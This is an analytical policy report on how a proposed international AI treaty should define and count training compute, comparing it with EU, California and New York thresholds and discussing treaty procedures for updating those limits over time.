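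The formula also leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with the others in a passage, which grows with the passage's length. The Commission says this omission is negligible if a model has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in a passage, a condition that practically every language model meets. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that the Commission cites sets a stricter condition, based on the width of the model's layers, and training on very long documents can fail to meet it. An annex that copied the Commission's footnote would undercount the compute used in such training.

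#### From the hardware

An inspector who can't see the model can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, the top speed per chip, utilisation (the share of top speed achieved) and time. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B and a utilisation of 38% to 43%. These figures give between 4.2 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10% to 24% more than the formula gives, perhaps because the chip-hours include time lost to interruptions.

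The European Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP after using 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the permitted error. This is tolerable when the threshold only triggers paperwork and the Commission can designate models below it. Under a prohibition, the parties would need to know which estimate prevails.

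An agreement would also need a rule on repeated calculations. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The Commission excludes the repeated operations. The MIRI draft counts "the number of mathematical operations done", which seems to include them. On that reading, a run that comes to 8 × 10^23 FLOP at six operations would come to 1.07 × 10^24 at eight and be illegal.

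#### Number formats

Chips process 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones, so developers increasingly train in 8-bit formats. In the MIRI draft, total compute is either the number of operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, "whichever is higher".

Suppose a developer performs 1.6 × 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers. If an 8-bit operation is worth half a 16-bit one, the run is equivalent to 8 × 10^23 16-bit operations, which would be legal. But the rule counts whichever figure is higher, in this case the actual number of operations, so the run is over the limit. A run of 6 × 10^23 operations on 32-bit numbers is also over the limit, because it is equivalent to 1.2 × 10^24 16-bit operations.

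The strict treatment of low-precision numbers is sensible, because a model trained successfully at 8 bits learns about as much from each operation as one trained at 16 bits. The Commission gets the same result by counting operations equally at every precision, though it would allow the 32-bit run.

Another gap is that Scher and colleagues name only floating-point operations, while some chips do fast arithmetic on integers. A developer who trained with integers could therefore argue that its total was zero. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) quotes the threshold in California's SB 53 as 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Adding "integer or" to the definition by Scher and colleagues would prevent that argument.

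### Whether successive runs add up

The MIRI draft prohibits "any training run" above 10^24 FLOP and "any post-training run" above 10^23. It defines post-training as a separate run and does not add runs together. A developer could therefore train an existing model in ten further runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, using nine times the post-training limit in total without exceeding it in any single run. An inspector could argue that the ten runs were one "computational process", but the draft's separation of pre-training from post-training weakens that argument.

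The text and the notes also differ on which models the post-training limit covers. In the notes, Scher and colleagues say the limit is meant for models created before the agreement. They count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, many of them freely available. But the definition in the text covers post-training of any model. A new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning would stay well under the main ban's threshold, but its reinforcement learning would be illegal.

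SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a run. On a literal reading, though, anyone who fine-tunes a model that another developer trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has also produced a frontier model, however little compute the fine-tuning used.

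The Commission avoids this by treating outsiders differently from the original developer. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't determine or estimate that figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, so about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission chose a relative cutoff because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model.

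This rule would not work as a prohibition. It would allow an outsider to spend 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on improving Llama 3.1 405B, over 100 times the MIRI limit for post-training, and would allow the most additional training on the largest models. Several outsiders could also train a model in turn, each staying below a third. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, instead set a fixed fine-tuning limit of 3 × 10^25 operations (California State Assembly).

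### The thresholds compared

The table sets the MIRI draft beside four laws. The American thresholds are ten times the EU's and a hundred times the MIRI ban.

| Text | Threshold | What exceeding it means | Are later runs added? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^22 FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring | Not stated | Proposal |
| | 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Ban | Not stated | |
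| | 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Not stated | |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk | Yes, for the same provider | In force |
| Commission guidelines | 10^23 FLOP | Model is probably general-purpose | Yes, for the same provider | Not binding |
| | A third of the original model's compute | Modifier becomes a provider | Not stated | |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Safety and transparency duties | Yes | Signed September 2025 |
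| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Safety and transparency duties | Follows California | In force from January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological data | Reporting to the US government | Not stated | Revoked January 2025 |

New York's law changed most in 2026. The original version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), it also covered smaller models if a developer spent at least $5 million transferring capabilities to them from a frontier model. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

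New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's law on which models it covers (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). It also adopts California's revenue test for additional duties (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Published summaries differ on whether the amendments kept the provision about smaller models.

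In April 2026 the European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave 10^23, 10^25 and the one-third rule. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission's consultation paper had proposed 10^22 for the lower figure. The Commission raised it to 10^23 before the guidelines were final, after deciding that the small models it had used as examples were research projects that the law wasn't meant to cover.

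### Hard cases

#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, generating the attempts may take more computing than learning from them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, whereas training on it takes six. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on the best tenth:

- Generating the attempts: 2 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP
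- Training on the best: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^11 = 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP

The total is 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, above the MIRI limit for post-training, but the parameter updates alone are less than half the limit. The words "any computational process" and the explicit mention of reinforcement learning suggest that Scher and colleagues would count both the text generation and the updates. A developer could argue that generating text doesn't optimise anything, especially if the attempts were produced in another building.

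California counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes the model's attempts at tasks. The Commission's guidelines do not mention these attempts, but they count the compute used to generate synthetic data that the developer discards, so they probably count failed attempts too. The guidelines exclude the compute for training a separate model that scores the attempts.

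Leaving out the attempts would also make the agreement harder to enforce, because it would exempt the work that is easiest to hide. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), reinforcement learning needs fewer parameter updates between devices, which makes it easier to spread over many sites.

#### Synthetic data

Developers increasingly train on text that other models have written. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten. The compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer had to generate them to find the ten.

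It makes an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data, since a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. That is reasonable for data collected from the internet, but a developer could exclude its own synthetic data by publishing it first. Publishing the data would help competitors, which would deter a company more than a government.

The MIRI draft does not count compute used to generate data, because generating data doesn't change a model's parameters. It can still restrict data generation through its rule that runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, since it treats data generation as one of the methods behind frontier models. SB 53 does not mention data generation.

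#### Distillation

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Suppose Llama 3.1 405B writes a trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a student with 8 billion parameters. There are three possible totals:

| What counts | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Training the student and writing its data | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| All of that and the teacher's own training | 3.9 × 10^25 |

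Under the MIRI draft, the total is the lowest figure, which is high enough to require monitoring but only a twentieth of the threshold for the ban. The Commission would use the middle figure if the data were private, because its count excludes the compute used to train the teacher model. New York's original law did not require this calculation, because it treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

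There is good reason to leave the teacher's training out of a student's compute total. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models, so counting it would add the compute of dozens of other models to almost any new one. But leaving it out seriously weakens an agreement that allows existing models to stay in use, because each of the 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP could be a teacher. The inspectors could keep distillation off the list of approved techniques, but that would not affect students small enough to train below 10^22 FLOP, such as a model with a billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

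#### Merged models

A developer can merge models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no computation. Merging works best when the models descend from the same base. Three teams could each use 9 × 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune a base model that took 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, then merge the results. None of these runs is large enough to be banned under the MIRI draft, and averaging is arguably not a training run.

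The Commission includes the training compute of all the combined models, but does not explain how to count a shared base. The total is 8.7 × 10^23 FLOP if the base is counted once and 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP if it is counted three times. Only the lower figure makes sense, because the base was trained once. In California, the outcome would depend on whether merging is a "material modification".

#### Abandoned experiments

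Developers train many small models to choose the settings for a large run. The Commission does not count experiments that help only through "lessons learnt by humans", including failed attempts to generate data. The MIRI draft counts large hyperparameter searches that update parameters. A search made up of 200 trial runs of 10^22 FLOP each would total 2 × 10^24 FLOP and be illegal under the draft. The Commission would probably count none of it. SB 53 does not mention experiments on other models.

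The Commission's exception assumes that a person reads the experiments' results. If an AI system runs the experiments and adjusts the next run by itself, no person learns from them, and the developer may have to count all the compute. A better test for a treaty would be whether the final model contains any parameters from the experiment.

#### Computing at the time of use

Running a trained model is called inference, and the model can often do better if its user lets it reason for longer or make many attempts and choose the best. *Beyond Training* compares the thresholds in the EU, the United States and Britain and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. The MIRI draft's training limits don't cover inference either, because it doesn't change the model's parameters.

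If inference were added to the training total, a cumulative limit would catch popular services and miss intensive use of a model on a single problem. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10^11 operations to write a token. If it made 10,000 attempts at one problem and each took 10,000 tokens, the attempts would use 8 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the MIRI monitoring threshold. An ordinary chatbot service that wrote a trillion tokens a day with the same model would pass 10^24 FLOP in 30 hours. A limit per task would track the danger more closely, but inspectors would have to see what users were asking and decide where one task ended.

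### Possible wording

For training, these cases suggest a definition that follows the model instead of the individual run:

> "Training run" means all the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, together with the computation that generates training data or attempts for that model, even if the developer discards the results. Interruptions do not end a run. All runs in a model's history count together, whoever carried them out. If a model combines others, the total includes the computation for each, with any shared part counted once. For a model that existed before this Agreement entered into force, the count begins on that date. Each operation on integers or floating-point numbers of up to 16 bits counts as one, and operations on longer numbers count in proportion to their length. If a developer cannot document the share of peak speed that its chips achieved, the total is calculated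 as if they ran at peak speed.

Under this wording, ten small runs on an old model would count together towards the 10^23 limit. A new model would need only the 10^24 limit, since that total would already include its post-training. A developer could not exclude data by publishing it, because the developer would still have generated the data for its own model. The total would include the compute a teacher model used to write data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The definition's last sentence gives developers a reason to keep records, since assuming that accelerators ran at full speed would more than double most totals.

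Abandoned experiments would count only if the final model descended from them. Parties that wanted to limit research itself would need a separate article. Adding up a model's whole history also creates work for anyone who modifies a freely available model, because they need to know how much compute earlier modifiers used. The agreement could require everyone who releases a model to publish its running total, but many modifiers are anonymous, and some would underreport.

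### The dispute over training compute

Even a precise count of training compute is useful only if compute is related to danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute works well as a first filter because regulators can measure it before deployment, outsiders can check it, and it correlates with capability. They did not think it should decide on its own which safety measures a model needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites them to support the claim that the size of a pre-training run is "sometimes" a proxy for risk.

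The correlation comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall as its developer uses more compute. But they predict average error much better than specific abilities, such as finding flaws in software. They also depend on developers continuing to use compute in much the same way.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against thresholds, also in 2024. According to *Beyond Training*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore improvements made when a model is in use. A smaller model with better data can outperform a larger, older one.

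Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of this criticism and still want a threshold as a filter. The EU AI Act allows corrections in both directions, but a treaty ban leaves less room for error. If 10^24 FLOP is too high, a dangerous model may already exist before anyone notices. If it is too low, the parties give up useful models without becoming safer. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they write that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

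More recent criticism concentrates on inference and distillation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that distillation makes the size of a model's own training run a poor guide to what the model can do, and recommends including inference in any measure of performance. It cites a reported ratio of training to inference compute of about 1:4. At that ratio, a measure based only on training would leave out most of the compute, but most of the omitted compute may be routine work for customers, so the ratio doesn't indicate how much danger the measure would miss.

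*Beyond Training* describes four ways for a developer to stay below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model, and using much more inference than would normally be economical. Counting all the compute in a model's history, as the wording above does, deals with much of the first three. The paper suggests, as an illustration without measurements, that extra inference could give a model trained with 10^24 FLOP the abilities of one trained with 10^26. The amount of training compute that inference can replace probably varies a great deal between tasks. Using inference to make extra attempts helps most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

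*Beyond Training* reports that Pistillo and colleagues support compute thresholds if regulators combine them with capability tests and monitoring after release, while Watson proposes a weighted score that includes other sources of capability. A weighted score might be more accurate, but two rival governments would have to agree on every weight and verify every component. Verification is already a weakness of thresholds based on compute alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. An agreement that gave inspectors access to the chips would improve on self-reporting.

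Controlling inference between hostile states looks much harder. *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict it and finds that 15 already have some commercial technology behind them, but that none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, which is the case a treaty has to cover. For now this is the strongest argument for keeping the limit on training, and for setting it low enough to account for the gains from heavy inference. If the hundredfold gain from inference held across dangerous tasks, a model trained just below the MIRI ban could perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit.

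## Providing for changes after entry into force

Better algorithms and data keep reducing the computing needed for a given capability, so a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP restricts capability less each year. If the computing needed falls to a third each year, then after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP can produce a capability that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the agreement began. If it falls to a sixth each year, the same run can match one that took 36 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

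The cluster limit erodes in the same way. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold yearly gain and conclude that the size of cluster inspectors must monitor would also fall by a factor of three each year. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall below two after two years, and to about 0.42, or one RTX 5090 gaming card, after three years and four months. According to *The Closing Window*, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible in roughly this case, when a dangerous model can be trained on a single consumer chip.

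### How fast the limits erode

The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a yearly efficiency gain of about 2.7×, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the range as roughly 2× to 6×. With updated data, the interval from Ho and colleagues' study widens to between 1.5× and 64×.

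Other methods give very different figures:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the gain at about 1.6× a year if the training data and the size of the model stay fixed.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from what it costs to run openly available models, removes the effect of cheaper hardware, and arrives at about 3×.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks for models that reached a known capability with less training compute than any before them. Its estimate corresponds to a halving every two months, but it depends on weights that the author chose subjectively.

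The figures differ partly because they count different things. Gundlach's leaves out better data, while MIRI's includes gains that a developer makes by following others' work. A treaty should use the broader measure, since a model is just as dangerous whether its developer improved the data or the algorithm.

The evidence is also thin. Ho reviewed it in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and found error bars running from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Developers often don't publish their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. Some estimates are trend lines fitted to only a handful of models. Ho's best guess, which he says might change from day to day, is 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

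The table shows what this range would mean for a limit of 10^24 FLOP after two years.

| Yearly gain | A run of 10^24 FLOP does the work of | Limit needed to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 2.6 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 3× | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 6× | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 10× | 10^26 | 10^22 |
| 60× | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^20 |

If Ho's best guess is right, the ban threshold would have to fall within two years to the level at which monitoring now begins under the MIRI draft.

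An agreement would probably slow this erosion, though nobody knows by how much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many of the measured gains may come from developers using more compute, because some innovations help more in larger runs. In its experiments, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds at the scale of modern models, a cap on compute would also limit some of the efficiency gains. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the MIRI limit. Distillation, which Ho thinks explains some of the fastest gains, also requires only an existing model to learn from, not a larger run.

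The MIRI draft also bans research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues give three reasons for not relying on the thresholds alone. First, training efficiency improves steadily. Second, it can improve suddenly. By the estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at once. Third, researchers might succeed with an approach that needs far less computing than deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models. Scher and Thiergart add that AI systems may automate algorithmic research relatively early, which would speed it up further. An update procedure therefore has to allow for both gradual and sudden gains in efficiency.

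### Six ways to change a number

Treaties can provide for later changes in several ways, from a full amendment to a number that changes automatically. The table lists these procedures roughly from most to least demanding, although renewal, in the last row, can be as demanding as an amendment.

| Procedure | Speed | Legitimacy | Who can block a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment that states ratify one by one | Years | Highest, since each state consents to the change itself | Any state can stay outside it; under some treaties one refusal stops it for everyone |
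| Annex change that binds unless a party objects | About a year | States consent in advance to the procedure | Depends on the effect of an objection |
| Decision by a treaty body | Months | Weaker for states that lose the vote or have no seat | A blocking minority, or any member with a veto |
| Emergency order by an official | Hours or days | Weakest, so the order should expire | Whoever has to confirm it |
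| Automatic indexing | Immediate, on a fixed date | States consent in advance to a formula | Nobody, unless the parties agree to suspend it |
| Expiry and renewal | Fixed date | High, since states consent again each term | Any state whose consent the renewal needs |

The effect of an objection matters more than the deadline for making one. Under the whaling convention of 1946, a government that objects to a new catch limit within 90 days is exempt from it. Norway objected to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling and still hunts whales legally. A compute limit under the same rule would fail, because the state most likely to object is the one planning a large training run.

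Indexing avoids repeated negotiations but requires a formula, and the estimates above vary enough that the formula could be badly wrong. A limit of 10^24 FLOP that fell threefold each year would be 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years. If the true annual gain were 1.6×, that limit would be more than six times too strict, and if the gain were 10×, it would be 37 times too loose.

An expiry date forces governments to review a number, but it also gives each of them a chance to let the limit lapse. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and the parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. An AI agreement could keep its ban in force when a number expires by providing that a stricter number applies if the parties can't agree on a new one.

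### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a simpler procedure for changing limits than for adding new substances. Under Article 2, the parties can adjust the limits on substances already listed. If they try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. An adjustment binds every party without ratification, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notification.

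The original protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In London in June 1990 the parties adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. The London meeting also added new substances, including carbon tetrachloride, which required an amendment. The same governments adopted both London changes on the same day, but the adjustment was in force after eight months and the amendment after 25, and the amendment then bound only the states that had ratified it.

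The heavy procedure can take years, as it did for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Industry adopted HFCs as substitutes for CFCs because they do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed in 2009 that the protocol should cover them. The parties did not agree until 15 October 2016, in Kigali, and the amendment took effect on 1 January 2019. China joined it in 2021, and the United States ratified it in October 2022.

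The Montreal Protocol would have adapted much more slowly if every change to the CFC limits had required an amendment, as adding HFCs did. This is a reason to use general definitions in a compute agreement. If "AI chip" means any device that passes a functional test, the agreement already covers next year's chip and only the numbers need adjusting. A new kind of duty, such as a limit on inference, would still need an amendment.

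An important difference from CFCs is that a FLOP limit becomes less effective with each month of delay, whereas a tonne of CFCs remained just as dangerous throughout the negotiations.

### Novichok and the chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an objection procedure for technical changes to its annexes, including the schedules of chemicals. Under Article XV, the Director-General has 60 days from receiving a proposal to evaluate it, and the Executive Council has 90 days from the same date to make a recommendation. If the Council supports the change, the parties then have 90 days to object. If none objects, the change counts as approved and takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. The process can therefore take about a year even when no party objects.

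An objection sends the proposal to the conference of all parties, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. A single state can therefore delay a change but can't prevent it, and objecting doesn't exempt that state from the change.

The parties first used this procedure to extend the schedules after the attack in Salisbury, England, on 4 March 2018, when someone poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent. Soviet chemists had developed this family of agents decades earlier, but it was not on the schedules. The steps were:

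- 16 October 2018: the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two groups of Novichok agents. Russia later made a proposal of its own.
- 14 January 2019: the Executive Council recommended the joint proposal, 90 days after it was made.
- 27 November 2019: the conference of all parties adopted both the joint proposal and a version of the Russian one, by consensus. An objection to the Council's recommendation had sent the matter there.
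- 7 June 2020: the new entries took effect, 27 months after the attack and almost 20 months after the first proposal.

The convention's general purpose criterion limited the harm from the delay because it already prohibited Novichok as a weapon. The schedules added the duty to declare and inspect. A similar general definition in an AI agreement would also cover new devices, but it would not fix an outdated numerical threshold.

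Applied to a compute limit, the waiting times between adoption and entry into force alone would have had these effects:

| Change | Wait | Erosion at 3× a year | Erosion at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novichok, 2019 | 6 months | 1.8× | 3.4× |
| London adjustment, 1990 | 8 months | 2.1× | 4.9× |
| London amendment, 1990 | 25 months | 10× | 130× |
| Kigali Amendment, 2016 | 27 months | 11× | 160× |

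Amending the agreement is too slow a way to update compute thresholds. Even the faster procedures would work only if the parties based each new threshold on the capabilities they expected models to have when it took effect, not on those they had just measured.

### The procedure in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues assign the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert organ, to keep the numbers current. It may test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which would show how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. Its Director-General then proposes changes to "technical definitions and safeguard protocols". The Executive Council, which at first consists of only the United States and China, oversees the body, and each member can veto its decisions.

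If inaction "poses a security risk", the Director-General can make a change alone. The change takes effect immediately but lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, again with a veto for each member.

#### What the emergency power reaches

The draft lists three things that the Director-General may change in an emergency: the FLOP thresholds, the size of "covered compute clusters" and the boundaries of restricted research. The list does not include the definition of an AI chip, the formula for an H100-equivalent, the 25 Gbit/s bandwidth test or the definition of a training run.

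Suppose a company begins selling a fast processor that arguably falls outside the words "integrated circuits". The Director-General could cut the cluster limit from 16 H100-equivalents to one, but this would not restrict the new processors if they are not AI chips, because they would not count toward the limit. She would have to propose a new definition through the ordinary procedure, and either government could veto it, including the one whose company made the processor. The emergency power should therefore also allow her to classify a named device as an AI chip temporarily.

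The wording also has smaller faults. It uses "covered compute cluster" where the defined term is "covered chip cluster". The ordinary power to propose changes covers Articles IV to VII, IX and X but omits Article VIII, although that article allows the Technical Body to change the boundaries of restricted research under Article III. The version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website includes Article VIII.

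#### How the veto works

An ordinary change seems to take effect unless a Council member vetoes it, but the draft sets no deadline for the veto. An emergency change needs the Council's active approval after thirty days, so a government could stop an urgent reduction by doing nothing.

A member could even argue that its veto over "decisions by the CTB" lets it block an emergency decision on the first day. The notes to the draft support that reading, since they expect rapid decisions to survive a possible veto. On the other hand, nothing prevents the Director-General from issuing the same order again on day 31, and the text doesn't say that she may only tighten limits. The parties would need to settle these points in advance.

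Scher and colleagues regard the need for consensus as a strength because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax the limits. This is true of a limit whose effect stays constant, but a fixed compute limit becomes looser as algorithms improve, so a veto over reductions helps any state that wants a looser limit. Review conferences every three years do not solve this, because if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the limit would loosen by a factor of 27 between conferences.

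Other countries have little say over amendments, which take effect once the Executive Council agrees on them. The United States and China could therefore rewrite the agreement for every party, and the rest could only make recommendations or withdraw. This procedure is fast, and Scher and colleagues defend it as reflecting who leads in AI. Governments with no seat on the Council might reasonably hesitate to accept it.

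The website version goes to the other extreme by letting a 15-member Council confirm emergency changes by a majority of those voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six countries could keep a lower threshold in force even if the United States and China both objected. Neither superpower is likely to accept that rule. Amendments to the main text fail if any party rejects them, which would make the text almost impossible to change.

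### What a legislature has agreed to

An annex change can bind a state internationally before the state has updated its domestic law. If the Director-General lowered the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, an American company might be halfway through a 6 × 10^23 FLOP training run that was legal when it began. The United States would be obliged to the other parties to stop the run, but its courts could not punish the company unless domestic law incorporated the new threshold.

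#### The United States

When the US Senate consents to a treaty, it also consents to the treaty's procedure for technical changes, so annex changes do not normally come back for a vote. Formal amendments still need its consent. The Senate can ask to be kept informed of annex changes, as it did in its 1997 resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires the president to notify the Foreign Relations Committee of any proposed addition to the convention's schedules of chemicals and to report on its likely effects.

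American courts are wary of treating decisions made after a treaty's ratification as law. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group argued that American rules on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, violated such decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the decisions were political commitments that it could not enforce. The court warned that if they automatically became domestic law, Congress might have unconstitutionally handed its power to an international body. The case concerned exemptions rather than an adjustment of the phase-out schedule, but the court's reasoning could also be a problem for an emergency power over AI companies.

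Congress can reduce the problem with a statute that anticipates changes. The Clean Air Act, as amended in 1990, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its phase-out schedule if the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopt a faster one. An AI statute could do the same within limits set by Congress. It could also require a licence for each run above 10^22 FLOP and make the licence subject to the current annex, so that a company would know from the start that its permission might change.

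#### Germany

Article 59 of Germany's constitution requires parliament to approve important treaties by statute. In 2001, the Federal Constitutional Court considered how far that approval extends, after the government had agreed to a new strategic concept for NATO without asking parliament. The court allowed the agreement because the concept developed the existing treaty without changing it. A development that went beyond the programme parliament had approved would need new approval.

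Parliament can also authorise the government to bring annex changes into force by regulation, but Article 80 requires the statute to specify the content, purpose and scope of that power. Under this approach, the original approval would probably cover a lower training threshold, but probably not a new limit on how people use finished models.

### Possible wording

Both legal systems favour changes that stay within a range the legislature has seen. For the training thresholds, an annex could provide:

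On each anniversary of entry into force, the training thresholds are divided by a number from 1 to 10, which the Technical Body chooses based on its tests, or by 3 if it chooses none. The new thresholds take effect after 60 days unless every member of the Executive Council rejects them. Raising a threshold requires every member's consent. In an emergency, the Director-General may issue a 30-day order that lowers a threshold or declares a named device to be an AI chip. The Director-General may extend the order once, for 60 days, and no member may veto it during that time. Nobody may be punished for a training run begun before a change, but the Technical Body may order the run to stop.

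This reverses the effect of the veto, so that one government could stop the limit from rising but not from falling. The cluster limit is left out because lowering it forces owners to move hardware, which takes longer than 60 days, and because dividing it by three a few times would reduce it to a single chip.

The United States and China might well refuse to accept majority decisions on the threshold. Governments accepted them for refrigerants, but a mistaken cut in a training threshold could harm them far more, and dividing it by ten two years in a row would end almost all monitored training. They could narrow the divisor's range to between 1 and 4 and require consensus for larger cuts. But if Ho's best guess of 10× is right, the limit would still weaken by a factor of 2.5 each year.

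## Interpretive statements and ratification understandings

An update procedure can change a numerical limit, but it doesn't settle what the agreement's terms mean. Two governments can accept a limit of 16 H100-equivalents and still disagree about whether a gaming card is an AI chip. If they reopened the text to settle that, each could demand other changes in return, so governments often record their interpretation in a separate statement.

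| Instrument | Who makes it | When | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed statement | All the parties together | Usually at signature | All the parties |
| Exchange of notes | Two governments, in matching letters | At any time | Both, if they intend that; otherwise it is evidence of what they meant |
| Interpretative declaration | One state | At any time, unless the treaty sets a deadline | No other state, unless it agrees |
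| Reservation | One state | On signing or joining | Changes duties between its author and the states that accept it |
| Senate condition | The US Senate | On consenting to ratification | The president |
| Senate understanding | The US Senate | On consenting to ratification | The president, who must pass it on; the other party only if it agrees |
| Senate declaration | The US Senate | On consenting to ratification | Nobody; it expresses the Senate's intent |

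The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles, came with a whole collection of such statements. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) sorts them by how far the other side had committed itself:

- The heads of both delegations initialled the agreed statements. One measured a radar's "potential" as its average power in watts times its antenna area in square metres, and another set a general limit of three million. A 30,000-watt radar with a 100-square-metre antenna would be exactly at the limit. An agreed statement could define an H100-equivalent in the same way.
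- The common understandings mostly record a statement and a reply. In January 1972 the Americans asked whether the ban on mobile systems ruled out all launchers and radars that were not permanently fixed. The Soviet delegation answered in April that there was "a general common understanding on this matter".
- The unilateral statements record only the American view. One listed events that would lead the United States to regard a missile as "tested in an ABM mode", a phrase in the treaty. The document gives no Soviet answer, and the two governments had to negotiate a further agreed statement on the phrase in 1978.

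### The rules of interpretation

The general rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). China is a party, but the United States signed the convention without ever ratifying it. The International Law Commission (2018), a UN body of legal experts, concludes that the convention's rules on interpretation also apply as customary law, which binds states that have not joined.

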